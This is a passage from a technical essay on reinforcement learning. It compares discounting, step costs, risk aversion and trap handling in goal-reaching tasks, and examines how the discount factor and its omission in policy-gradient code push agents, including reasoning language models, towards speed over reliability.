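The risk-averse agents used either no discounting or hyperbolic discounting, so the experiment didn't test CVaR with γ = 0.99. The figures come from three training runs per setting, with no measure of spread. All the agents in the larger tests on Atari games were risk-neutral, so the evidence that discounting and risk aversion can be controlled separately comes from this one small task.

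Moghimi and colleagues prove that if the utility function is smooth and always increasing, a discounting agent's choices approach those of a risk-neutral agent as time passes. Discounting shrinks late rewards, so they can change the total only slightly. Over a small enough range, a smooth utility function is almost a straight line, and an agent with a straight-line utility function is risk-neutral. An agent that is cautious at the start of a long task may therefore take much larger risks near the end.

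In a goal-reaching task, making an agent more averse to risk can have the same effect as raising its discount factor. Suppose a designer tries to make an agent with γ = 0.99 more cautious by having it maximise the average square root of its return. With R = 1, the square root of 0.99^T is about 0.995^T, so the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one with γ ≈ 0.995. It is more careful, but also more patient. CVaR avoids this because it averages the returns of the worst attempts rather than transforming each return separately.

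### A limit on lost reliability

Planning researchers have studied the same problem starting from agents that put success first. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk upstream and swim across, drifting towards the waterfall with some probability at each stroke, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. One established planning criterion maximises the chance of success and considers cost only to break ties, the same order of priority as a Blackwell optimal policy. It always chooses the bridge, because swimming is never perfectly safe. Freire and Delgado argue that a planner should accept a small increase in risk to avoid a huge cost.

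Discounting makes an agent accept some risk of failure to save time. Suppose a person walks upstream from the top of a waterfall and then swims across the river. Each metre walked and each stroke takes one time step. Three successful strokes take the person across, but each stroke fails with probability 0.2, and a failed stroke carries the person one metre downstream. A person who starts k metres above the waterfall goes over it on the k-th failed stroke. With γ = 0.9, the best distance to walk is 3 metres, which gives a 94.2 per cent chance of surviving. With γ = 0.99 it is 5 metres (99.5 per cent), and with γ = 0.999 it is 6 metres (99.9 per cent). Even with γ as close to 1 as ordinary computer arithmetic allows, the person would start swimming within 30 metres.

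But the compromise that suits this river may work badly in another task. Freire and Delgado prove that for any fixed discount factor, there is a task in which it favours a policy with a lower chance of success. Their proof concerns discounted step costs, but the exchange rate γ^d implies the same for a discounted goal reward. Because γ^d approaches zero as d grows, the agent may give up almost all of its chance of success to save time. With γ = 0.999, an agent will accept failing 99 times in 100 if the safe route is about 4,600 steps longer.

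GUBS, which stands for Goals with Utility-Based Semantic, sets such a limit. It gives each attempt a utility that falls as its cost rises, and adds a fixed bonus K if the attempt reaches the goal. If the first part always lies between 0 and 1, an agent will exchange a policy with success probability p for a less reliable one with success probability p′ only if

p′/p > K/(K + 1)

With K = 1, the agent never gives up more than half its chance of success, however much time it could save. With K above 89, it won't let that chance drop from 0.90 to 0.89, even to cut the time from 1,000 steps to 1. The designer can choose K without knowing anything about the task.

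In their experiments, Freire and Delgado used an exponential function for the first part. With a cost of 1 per step, it equals γ^T for γ ≈ 0.905. If a failed attempt goes on accumulating costs forever, its utility is 0, and the value of a policy that succeeds in T steps with probability p is

p (γ^T + K)

The agent maximises the sum of a discounted reward of 1, which makes it hurry, and an undiscounted reward of K, which limits how much reliability it will give up for speed.

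The length of the job no longer cancels out. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, consider a shortcut that saves 10 steps. If the shortcut finishes at step 10, the agent accepts a failure rate of up to 16.8 per cent. If it finishes at step 50, the limit is 0.3 per cent, because the discounted part of the reward is almost zero by then, while the bonus is unchanged. Under ordinary discounting, the agent would accept up to 65 per cent in both cases.

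Since T includes the steps already taken, the agent becomes more careful as time passes and must track that time. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* counts this as a drawback of GUBS, because policies that depend on more than the current state are harder to compute and use. Freire and Delgado handle it by treating each combination of state and accumulated cost as a separate state. Their test river is a grid of 500 cells, and they track costs up to 1,000, so the planner must choose actions for about half a million combinations instead of 500.

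## How an explicit time cost differs from discounting

GUBS limits how much reliability is lost by adding an undiscounted reward for success. Designers who want speed usually use a simpler method, a step cost c, and many also keep the discount factor γ below 1. Whether the step cost then changes the agent's behaviour depends on how episodes can end.

### A step cost on top of a discounted reward

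Suppose the robot pays c at the start of each step and receives R when it reaches the charger after T steps. The discounted costs are c + cγ + … + cγ^(T−1), which add up to c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). The return is therefore

γ^T R − c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) = γ^T (R + c/(1−γ)) − c/(1−γ)

(If the robot incurred the cost at the end of each step, cγ would replace c.) The total discounted cost of an episode that never ends is B = c/(1−γ), so the return is γ^T (R + B) − B.

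An episode that never ends fits the same formula, because γ^T shrinks to 0 and leaves −B. If episodes can end only at the goal, the expected return of any policy is

(R + B) × (average of γ^T) − B

Without the step cost, it would be R times the same average. The policy with the highest average is best either way, so the step cost doesn't change how policies rank.

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, B is 1. The time cost lowers the return of the 10-step route from 0.904 to 0.809 and that of the 20-step route from 0.818 to 0.636. This doubles the gap between them, just as doubling R would. It doesn't strengthen the robot's preference for speed, because the robot still accepts exactly the same gambles on how long a route will take.

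The result also holds with no goal reward. A maze robot that receives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, gets a return of 100γ^T − 100 if it reaches the exit after T steps, so it ranks policies exactly as it would if its only reward were a discounted prize at the exit. A designer who uses a step penalty to avoid discounting also has to set γ to 1.

### When failure also ends the episode

An attempt that fails and ends after T steps incurs the step costs but doesn't receive R, so its return is γ^T B − B. Compared with never ending, a success is worth γ^T (R + B) and a failure γ^T B, so the step cost acts as a bonus of B for ending, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.1 for c = 0.001 and 1.0 for c = 0.01. If R = 1, the larger bonus equals the reward for reaching the goal.

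This changes the robot's choice at the gap. Suppose a fall ends the episode at the moment when the robot would have arrived, and the safe route takes d steps longer. The shortcut returns γ^T (pR + B) − B and the safe route γ^(T+d) (R + B) − B, so the robot accepts any failure rate below

(1 − γ^d) × (1 + B/R)

The table gives this limit for d = 10, with γ = 0.99 and R = 1. The last column gives the longest job still worth doing if success is certain and the robot can instead end the episode at the start for a return of 0.

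| Step cost c | Bonus B for any ending | Failure accepted to save 10 steps | Longest job worth starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.6% | No limit |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10.5% | 238 steps |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 19.1% | 68 steps |

Adding a step cost of 0.01 to make the robot hurry also doubles the risk of falling that it will accept. A penalty of B for every failure cancels the bonus that a failed attempt gets for ending. A failed attempt then returns −B no matter when it ends, the same as an attempt that never ends, and the policies rank in the same order as they would without a step cost.

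Another remedy is to let only success end the episode, so that an agent can't escape further penalties by running out of time. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* does this for robots that receive −1 on every step until they reach a target. When a robot exceeds the time limit, the experimenters move it to a new starting position, penalize it for the time the reset takes, and continue the same episode with the same target. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has an undiscounted return of −385.

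### A step cost without discounting

As γ approaches 1, the limit on accepted failure approaches cd/R. At γ = 1 the expected return is

pR − c × (average number of steps over all attempts, failed ones included)

For short tasks, a fixed cost per step has nearly the same effect as discounting. When T is small compared with the effective horizon, γ^T R is roughly R − (1−γ)RT, which is the return under a step cost of c = (1−γ)R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the two returns start to differ noticeably after a few dozen steps.

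| Steps to success | Discounted reward | Undiscounted reward minus step costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.134 | −1.00 |

Discounting shrinks the reward for a late success but never makes it negative, so succeeding is always better than not trying. With the step cost, a success that takes more than 100 steps is worse than not trying, because its total reward is negative.

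When success is certain, the step cost ranks policies by their average duration. In the earlier choice between a gate that takes 11 steps on average and a route that always takes 10, a robot with a step cost takes the 10-step route whatever the value of c, while the discounting robot with γ = 0.9 tries the gate.

For the shortcut that saves 10 steps, the agent accepts a risk of up to 10c/R if failure ends the episode at the moment of arrival. With c = 0.01, this is 10 per cent for a prize of 1, 5 per cent for a prize of 2 and 1 per cent for a prize of 10. Under discounting alone, it is 9.6 per cent for every prize. A designer whose robot keeps falling can therefore make it more careful by raising the prize, but only if the pressure to hurry comes from a step cost.

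With an explicit time cost, the timing of a failure also matters. If the only danger on a 50-step shortcut is at the first step, a robot that falls there avoids the other 49 time penalties. With R = 1, this raises the accepted risk from 10 to 19.6 per cent. When an outcome reward is discounted instead, the timing of a failure has no effect, since early and late failures both return 0.

The two incentives also have different effects on unreliable jobs. When the safe route succeeds only half the time, the discounting robot will give up at most 4.8 percentage points of its chance of success to save 10 steps. If failures again come at the moment of arrival, the robot with the step cost will give up to 10 points, the same as when the safe route never fails.

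When prizes differ in size, the choice between them depends on their ratio under discounting and on their difference under a step cost. Suppose the robot can have a prize of 1 after 10 steps or a prize of 2 after 100. With a step cost of c = 0.01, it waits for the larger prize, since the returns are 0.90 and 1.00. With discounting at γ = 0.99, it takes the smaller one. If the designer halves both prizes, the robot with the step cost switches to the smaller prize, because the returns become 0.40 and 0, while the discounting robot's choice stays the same. Rescaling all the prizes therefore doesn't affect choices under discounting alone, but under a step cost it changes how much each step matters relative to the prizes.

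### Hopeless attempts

When an attempt can't succeed, a discounted outcome reward gives the agent no reason to stop. With an explicit penalty of 0.01 per step, stopping after 5 steps instead of 500 reduces the total penalty by 4.95.

Usually the agent doesn't know whether an attempt is hopeless. Suppose the robot is searching a building that has a charger with probability 0.5. If there is one, each step of the search finds it with probability 0.05. After n unsuccessful steps, the chance that a charger exists has fallen to

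0.95^n / (1 + 0.95^n)

The next step is worth taking if this chance, multiplied by 0.05 R, exceeds c. The chance falls with every unsuccessful step, so once a step is not worth its cost, no later step is either. With R = 1 and c = 0.01, the robot stops after 28 steps. This keeps it from searching until the time limit in a building without a charger, but the robot also misses 24 per cent of chargers. With R = 2, it stops after 43 steps and misses 11 per cent.

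A robot with a discounted reward and no step cost never stops searching, because each further step has some chance of success. Given enough time, it finds the charger in every building that has one, but it spends the whole time limit in every building that has none. Stopping after 28 steps is correct if each step really costs a hundredth of the prize. But if the designer set c only to encourage short routes, the robot gives up on nearly a quarter of its solvable tasks without saving any real cost.

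### Traps

So far, the episode has ended when the robot falls into the gap. Suppose instead that the robot stays at the bottom and keeps incurring the time cost c. The gap is then a *trap*, a state where the episode continues but the robot can no longer reach the goal.

Without discounting, the cost of a trap has no upper limit, so a plan with even a one-in-a-million chance of ending in one has an infinite expected cost. A plan that is certain to reach the goal can have a finite expected cost, and always beats the risky plan. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, prove that with an undiscounted step cost, the best plan is certain to reach the goal whenever some plan is. Neither a discounted step cost nor a discounted goal reward offers this guarantee. Their examples of traps are steep slopes for outdoor robots and staircases for indoor ones. For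 these robots, reaching the goal usually matters more than travel time.

The algebra at the start of this section shows why both discounted schemes lose the guarantee. With discounting, the loss from a trap is at most B, so saving enough time can outweigh a small chance of being trapped. Both schemes also rank plans by the average of γ^T, so they accept the same risks. At γ = 0.99, the robot will accept a 9.6 per cent chance of lying in the gap forever to save 10 steps, whether the scheme uses a prize or a cost. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) works out exactly when this happens, using Koenig's interpretation of a discounting agent as an optimist about uncertain durations.

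Their remedy, the Selective State-Deletion Method, works alongside a standard planner. Deleting states can restore the guarantee if the designer removes every state from which no plan is certain to reach the goal, along with every action that might lead to such a state. Every remaining state then has a route to the goal and a positive discounted value. A plan that circled forever among these states would have a value of 0 there, so it could not be the best plan. The planner can still discount, but it now chooses only among safe plans. The designer needs a model of the task good enough to identify the dangerous states in advance.

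The guarantee also depends on the existence of a safe policy, meaning one that is certain to reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) sets out the conditions for a stochastic shortest path problem, which has finitely many states and actions, a cost for each action, and a goal where the agent stays at no cost. First, some policy must be safe from every state. Second, any policy that might fail to reach the goal must have an infinite expected cost from the states where it might fail, which a positive cost on every step ensures. A trap anywhere in the task violates the first condition, but Kolobov and colleagues show that the best policy is still well defined if a safe policy exists from the starting state.

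If every plan risks a trap, every plan has infinite expected cost under an undiscounted step cost. The step cost therefore can't distinguish a plan that fails once in a million attempts from one that nearly always fails. Discounting can, because it gives the trap a finite cost, B.

Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways to restore the comparison without discounting. The first puts success first and uses cost only to break ties, which they consider suitable for a group climbing Mount Everest. The second puts a price D on failure. Their example is someone with a ticket to a concert in another city, who can take a private jet that almost guarantees arrival or a much cheaper scheduled flight with a connection, which may be late. They argue that the scheduled flight is the rational choice because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

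Charging D on entry to a trap is not quite enough. Suppose a state has only one action, which costs ε(D+1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a trap. The expected cost from that state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

This is more than the cost of already being in the trap, and raising D does not help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and give up in any state where continuing would cost at least that much. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version for agents still learning the task. In every state, it adds an action that takes the agent straight to the target at a fixed cost.

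If every attempt ends either at the goal or when the agent gives up, a penalty of D for giving up ranks policies in the same order as a goal reward of R = D, because the total rewards under the two schemes differ by the constant R on every attempt. Kolobov and colleagues show that a high enough D leads to the policies that put the chance of success first. Raising the goal reward far enough therefore has the same effect under a step cost, but it can't under discounting alone.

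In training, a time limit often takes the place of D. In *DISCOVER* (2025), the agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches its target, and an episode lasts H steps unless the agent succeeds sooner. Without discounting, a failure gives a total reward of −H. To finish in 10 steps instead of 20, the agent accepts a failure risk of up to 10/(H − 10). This is 11 per cent for a limit of 100 steps and 1 per cent for a limit of 1,000, so a longer time limit makes the agent more cautious even though the reward for each step is the same.

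Discounting can also keep an agent from a goal it could reach without risk. Suppose the robot can wait in a corridor at a cost of 1 per step, or take a lift straight to the charger at a single cost of 150. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a discounted cost of 100, so the robot never takes the lift. At γ = 0.995, waiting forever costs 200, so the robot takes it. Without discounting, waiting forever has an infinite cost, so the robot also takes the lift. The example depends on unequal costs, because if every step cost the same, reaching the goal would always cost less than never reaching it. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the conditions under which discounting makes an agent miss its goal. It recommends measuring costs in real resources such as time and energy, and ending the task at the goal, which makes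 an arbitrary discount factor unnecessary.

### Is a small step cost the same as discounting?

Ayoub and colleagues write that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in tasks with a maximum length and a reward of 1 for success. They infer that several methods that penalise the length of a language model's answers should put accuracy first and length second, as discounting does when γ is close enough to 1.

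The claim can be tested on their own approximation. Let L be the average length of a policy's successful attempts and M the average length of its failed ones. With R = 1 and γ close to 1, the two values are

discounting ≈ p − (1−γ) pL

step cost = p − c (pL + (1−p)M)

A step cost and discounting both put the chance of success first if c and 1−γ are small enough. If p = 1 and c = 1−γ, they are the same to this level of approximation. But if some attempts fail, the step cost also penalizes M, which doesn't affect the discounted value.

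Suppose two policies each solve 60 per cent of problems. The first uses an average of 100 tokens when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, while the second uses 120 when it succeeds and 200 when it fails. The first policy scores higher under discounting because its successes are shorter, and the length of its failures makes no difference. The second scores higher under the step cost because it averages 152 tokens per attempt instead of 460.

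The equivalence also holds for some tasks with failures. If every failed attempt runs to the time limit, M is the same for all policies, and at equal p the step cost favours the smaller L, just as discounting does. This is also true if the designer applies the step cost only to successful attempts. But a language model can end an attempt with a wrong answer at any point, so a cost on every token may rank policies differently from a discount.

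The difference matters in practice because failed attempts can account for much of a model's output. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured the length of answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong ones 11,519. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder maths competition, the averages were 7,462 and 14,269. Calculated from these averages and the number of answers of each kind, wrong answers made up 17 per cent of attempts but about 40 per cent of tokens on MATH500, and 70 per cent of attempts but about 82 per cent of tokens on AIME.

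A step cost would penalise every token directly, whether or not the answer is correct. A discounted outcome reward puts no direct pressure on the length of a wrong answer. Training may still shorten wrong answers, because the model often can't predict early on whether an attempt will succeed, so habits that shorten its correct answers may carry over.

### Premature stopping

Fatemi and colleagues argue in an appendix that a penalty on each step can create a strong *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, even though some very different policy would do better. For example, a model might learn to end its response early to keep the total penalty low, instead of solving the problem.

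An explicit time cost could teach a model to give up while it is still learning. Suppose the model solves 2 per cent of its problems and uses 200 tokens on each attempt. With a reward of R = 1 for a correct solution and a cost of c = 0.001 per token, its average return is 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.18. Stopping after one token returns −0.001, so training pushes the model towards stopping. A skilled model that solved 90 per cent of the problems in 200 tokens would earn 0.70, but a model that has stopped trying won't learn to solve them. With γ = 0.999 and no step cost, the model's attempts return about 0.016 on average and stopping returns 0, so it has no such incentive to give up.

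Fatemi and colleagues also doubt that one penalty can suit problems of different lengths. If success is certain and the reward R is 1, a solution of 10,000 tokens is worth attempting only if the per-token penalty c is below 0.0001. With a penalty that small, using 200 tokens on a problem that needs 100 reduces the return by only 0.01. A penalty low enough for the long problem therefore does little to discourage extra tokens on the short one.

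They consider discounting less harmful because it does not create these misleading local optima, but they warn that it shortens the agent's horizon, so a model may fail to learn the value of a correct answer that requires a long chain of reasoning. With γ = 0.9999, a reward after 10,000 tokens keeps 37 per cent of its value. They recommend leaving γ at 1 and encouraging short answers through λ, a setting that controls how the learning algorithm spreads credit for a reward over earlier steps.

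Fatemi and colleagues report no experiment that compares penalties with discounting, so their case rests on argument. Their argument about penalties is sound where the agent can end the attempt with little penalty. But discounting can also make an agent stop too early if an early guess has some chance of being right. Suppose a model can guess after 10 tokens and be right 20 per cent of the time, or reason for 200 tokens and be right 90 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.99, the guess is worth 0.181 and the reasoning 0.121, so the model should guess. With a penalty of 0.001 per token and no discounting, the returns are 0.19 and 0.70, so it should reason. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if a model changes too quickly under discounted training, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

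A penalty for failure can remove the incentive to give up without an answer. When Fatemi and colleagues trained models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, they gave 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response without an answer in the required format. If a designer added a cost of 0.001 per token, a 200-token attempt would score higher than giving no answer, even if it had no chance of success. A quick wrong answer would score higher still unless the longer attempt had at least a 13 per cent chance of success. Below that threshold, the model would stop early by guessing rather than by giving no answer.

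### Step costs when the agent can't quit

Where only the goal can end an episode, a step cost can help an untrained agent. An agent that starts with a value of 0 for every action and receives a reward only at the goal learns nothing until it first gets there. Penalising every step makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it has not, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate keeps trying new ones. Georgiev and colleagues describe this pattern in grid-navigation tests with equal step costs. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that penalising each action makes the search for a goal tractable, whereas earlier researchers had concluded that uninformed agents could need exponentially long. Choosing different starting values has the same effect. If an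 unskilled agent can end the episode without reaching the goal, the penalty can lead it to quit instead of exploring.

Experiments with robots support the use of step costs in tasks that the agent can end only by reaching the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* compares three rewards for moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. The first is −1 per step until the arm reaches the target and almost stops moving. The second rewards closeness to the target on every step and gives 1 for each step inside it. The third gives 1 for each step inside the target and nothing otherwise. With the second and third rewards, every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

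The experimenters trained 30 policies with each reward. Those trained with the step cost learned more slowly and less evenly, but eventually reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard version. They also stayed inside the target longer. On two real robot arms, policies trained with the step cost were only slightly faster than those trained with rewards for closeness.

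These results show that an agent can learn well from penalties alone, but they do not compare a step cost with a discounted goal reward. The alternatives instead rewarded the arm on every step at the target. Only the step-cost version required the arm to arrive at near-zero speed, which may explain why its policies stayed there longer. According to the paper, one advantage of the step cost is that the task needs no discounting, but the agents trained with γ = 0.99. Apart from the reset penalties, the step cost therefore ranked policies the same way a discounted reward for arrival would have.

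### Comparison by type of task

In the table, γ = 0.99 where there is discounting, c = 0.01 where there is a step cost, and R = 1 unless another prize is listed.

| Situation | Discounting only | Step cost only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain routes to the same goal | Takes the shorter | Takes the shorter | Takes the shorter |
| Certain success, uncertain duration | May accept a longer average for a chance of finishing early | Takes the lowest average duration | Same choice as discounting only |
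| Shortcut saves 10 steps, and failure ends the episode at the time of arrival | Accepts 9.6% failure for any prize | Accepts 10%, or 1% if R = 10 | Accepts 19.1%, or 10.5% if R = 10 |
| Shortcut saves 10 steps but may lead to a trap | Accepts a 9.6% risk | Accepts no risk | Accepts a 9.6% risk |
| Every plan risks a trap | Can rank the plans | Can't rank them, because all have infinite cost | Can rank the plans |
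| Prize of 1 after 10 steps or 2 after 100 | Takes 1 | Waits for 2 | Takes 1 |
| Attempt that can't succeed but can be ended | Has no reason to stop | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| Two policies with the same chance of success, below 100% | Prefers shorter successes if γ is close enough to 1 | Prefers the lower average length over all attempts | Counts all attempts, with extra weight on successes |

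## What the discount factor does inside learning algorithms

The comparisons so far have assumed that training finds the policy with the highest return. But γ also appears in the agent's learning formulas, and engineers often choose it for its effect there. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) call the task's discount factor the *evaluation discount factor* and the one the algorithm uses the *guidance discount factor*, which can be lower.

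### Why a lower discount factor makes learning easier

Suppose every reward carries independent random noise with variance σ². The noise in the return then has variance

σ² (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = σ² γ²/(1−γ²)

The variance from later rewards is about 49σ² at γ = 0.99 and 4.3σ² at γ = 0.9. If two actions differ only in the next reward, later rewards add only noise to the comparison, and an agent with γ = 0.9 needs about a tenth as many attempts to detect the difference as one with γ = 0.99.

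A lower γ, which shortens the planning horizon, can also limit the damage from errors in the agent's model, its estimate of what its actions lead to. With an exact model, planning over a shorter horizon than the task's true one can only make the plan worse. But *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, shows that when the agent has to estimate the model from data, the shorter horizon can produce the better policy.

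For example, suppose the robot knows of a charger 10 steps away that is worth 1. It also has rough estimates for ten other chargers, all 110 steps away and really worth 0.5. The highest of these ten estimates is likely to be too high, say 1.5. Without discounting, the robot goes to that charger and gets 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the estimate shrinks to 0.497 and the value of the nearby charger only to 0.904, so the robot correctly chooses the nearby one. But discounting shrinks accurate estimates as well as inflated ones, so the robot would also choose the nearby charger if a distant one really were worth 2.

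Amit and colleagues show what a lower γ does inside *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimated value V(s) of each state towards the next reward r plus γ times the estimated value V(s′) of the next state. Write γₑ for the evaluation discount factor. The gap that the algorithm tries to close can be rearranged as

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ) r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ) V(s) ]

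The bracket is the update for γₑ with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. Lowering γ therefore has the same effect as keeping γₑ and penalising large value estimates. Such a penalty, called a *regulariser*, limits how closely a learner fits the noise in a small sample. With γₑ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1 per cent of V(s).

In a goal-reaching task, this pull also makes the agent hurry. If the robot always reaches the charger, the undiscounted value is 1 at every distance. The pull lowers the estimate for every state, and because each estimate is built on that of the next state along the route, the reductions accumulate. A state n steps from the charger therefore has a value of 0.99ⁿ. The engineer used discounting to steady the estimates, but it also makes the robot willing to accept up to about a 9.6 per cent chance of failure to save 10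 steps.

Lowering the discount factor does improve learning, at least when data is scarce. Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks on a 4×4 grid. With few samples, a γ below the 0.99 used for evaluation gave clearly more accurate estimates. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, so that a short sample represented the whole poorly. They then trained simulated robots with up to 200,000 steps of experience. With the full 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, although the results varied widely between tasks.

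An engineer might try to get the same benefit without the pressure towards speed by using a different regulariser. Amit and colleagues compared a lower γ with an *L2 penalty*, a standard regulariser that penalises large parameters, and found similar gains on the grid tasks. But when a learner stores one number per state and its data covers the states evenly, the L2 penalty also pulls every value towards zero, so it would make distant states look worse, as a lower γ does. In neural networks, where the penalty applies to the connection weights instead, the two methods gave different gains and neither was consistently better.

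The side effect also appears in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert. According to *Generative predecessor models for sample-efficient imitation learning* (2019), agents with a low γ learn to prioritise returning quickly to states the expert visited over matching the expert's behaviour accurately in the long term.

### Testing without a discount

A defender of low discount factors can reply that γ is only a training aid, and that the designer can still judge the result by the undiscounted return. Amit and colleagues scored each policy trained on their simulated robots by its total undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes, and discounting often improved that score. If a γ of 0.99 produces a policy with a higher total reward than a γ of 0.999, the designer has good reason to use 0.99, even though the algorithm was nominally maximising the discounted return.

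This is a good defence where the score measures everything the designer cares about. It would catch the earlier example's agent that submits unchecked drafts at γ = 0.99, because its success rate would be 80 per cent, compared with 95 per cent at γ = 0.995. It would not catch a preference for speed that leaves the success rate unchanged. The robot's two routes to the charger both score 1, and so do a hastily written program and a careful one that pass the same tests. Testing also only selects among finished policies, all trained on discounted rewards. If later tasks offer more tempting shortcuts than the test tasks did, the agent may take them.

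### The weight that most code leaves out

*Policy-gradient* methods, which include the usual algorithms for training language models, make an action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. To raise the discounted return from the start of the episode, the exact formula weights the action at step t by

γ^t × (discounted return from step t onwards)

Practitioners usually leave out the factor γ^t but keep the discount inside the return (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020, *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*). *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the papers behind them acknowledged the omission.

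Omitting the factor γ^t strengthens the pressure towards speed late in an episode. Suppose the robot is on a 500-step route to a reward of 1, has taken t steps, and pauses for one step. Measured from its current state, the pause reduces the discounted return by (1−γ)γ^(500−t). The exact formula multiplies this by γ^t, which gives (1−γ)γ^500 for every t, because a wasted step delays the reward by one step wherever it occurs. Without the factor, the reduction grows as the robot gets closer to the reward. The table shows both quantities at γ = 0.99.

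| Steps already taken | Cost of a pause with γ^t | Cost of a pause without γ^t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 250 | 0.00007 | 0.0008 |
| 490 | 0.00007 | 0.009 |

The exact formula multiplies the update at step t by γ^t, but the usual code omits this factor. With γ = 0.99, the usual code discourages a pause at step 490 about 138 times as strongly as the exact formula does. Omitting the factor has a practical advantage, because an agent trained with it would learn very slowly from anything that happened late in a long episode.

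If the agent has separate parameters for each state, the omission does little harm. It changes the size of each state's update but not its direction, so training still favours the action with the highest discounted return from that state. In a neural network, however, one change affects behaviour in many states, so updates for late decisions can outweigh updates for early ones.

Suppose an agent has a single habit of making a 10-step check both at the start of a 500-step job and 10 steps before its end. The early check makes success 20 per cent more likely, and the late one makes it 5 per cent more likely. At γ = 0.99, the delay from each check reduces the discounted value by 9.6 per cent, so the early check produces a net gain of about 8.5 per cent and the late one a net loss of about 5 per cent. Together the checks raise the value of the whole job by about 3 per cent, and the exact formula,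 which includes the factor γ^t, strengthens the habit. Without that factor, the late loss counts about 138 times as much as it should, and training removes both checks.

Nota and Thomas give a more extreme example, in which one parameter controls the choice between actions A and B throughout a short task. Always choosing A earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing B earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, only the first reward should count, which favours A. But the usual update adds up the differences in immediate reward between the actions at every step. A is ahead by 2 at the first step and behind by 4 at the second, and the last step adds nothing because its reward doesn't depend on the action taken there. Training therefore leads to B, the worst policy with or without discounting. They chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and note that longer tasks can produce similar failures at γ = 0.99 or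 higher.

They also rewrite the usual update in a form that explains the failure. The update improves the discounted value of each state the agent visits, with a weight of 1 for the starting state and 1−γ for every later state. On a 500-step route at γ = 0.99, the later states have a combined weight of about 5, so they outweigh the starting state. But the update doesn't account for how changing the policy changes which states the agent reaches, a fault that *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also identifies. In the example, choosing A at the second step leads to the reward of 100, but the update gives it no credit for that.

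Nota and Thomas prove that for every γ below 1, there are tasks in which the usual update, which omits γ^t, is not the gradient of any function. Their proof covers only the plain update, and most of the eight algorithms add to it. They accept that methods without γ^t work well in practice and say that nobody has fully explained why.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update, which drops the factor γ^t, as a biased approximation to maximising the undiscounted return. That may describe the engineer's intention well, but the bias includes the pressure towards speed. Without γ^t, the update no longer gives less weight to actions later in the episode, but it still discounts each reward by how long after the action it arrives.

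The problem does not arise if the program scores a whole attempt as γ^T and gives every action in it that score, because γ^T = γ^t × γ^(T−t) already includes the missing factor γ^t.

### The difference between γ and λ

Many algorithms have a second setting between 0 and 1, λ (lambda), which also makes distant events count for less. It belongs to *generalised advantage estimation*, a method of judging how much better an action turned out than expected. A separate network predicts the value V of each state. At each step, the algorithm computes the surprise

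δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

and scores the action at step t by

δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

With λ = 0, the score uses only the next reward and the next prediction. With λ = 1, it uses all the observed rewards and subtracts the prediction for the current state. Values in between blend the two.

γ and λ have the same effect in the powers of γλ, but only γ appears in the surprise. Suppose the predictions are exact and the robot is certain to reach the charger. With γ = 1, every V is 1 until the robot arrives, so a pause produces no surprise for λ to weight. With γ = 0.99, a pause produces a surprise of −0.01V, whatever the value of λ. So γ changes the agent's objective, while λ changes how the agent estimates its progress from imperfect predictions.

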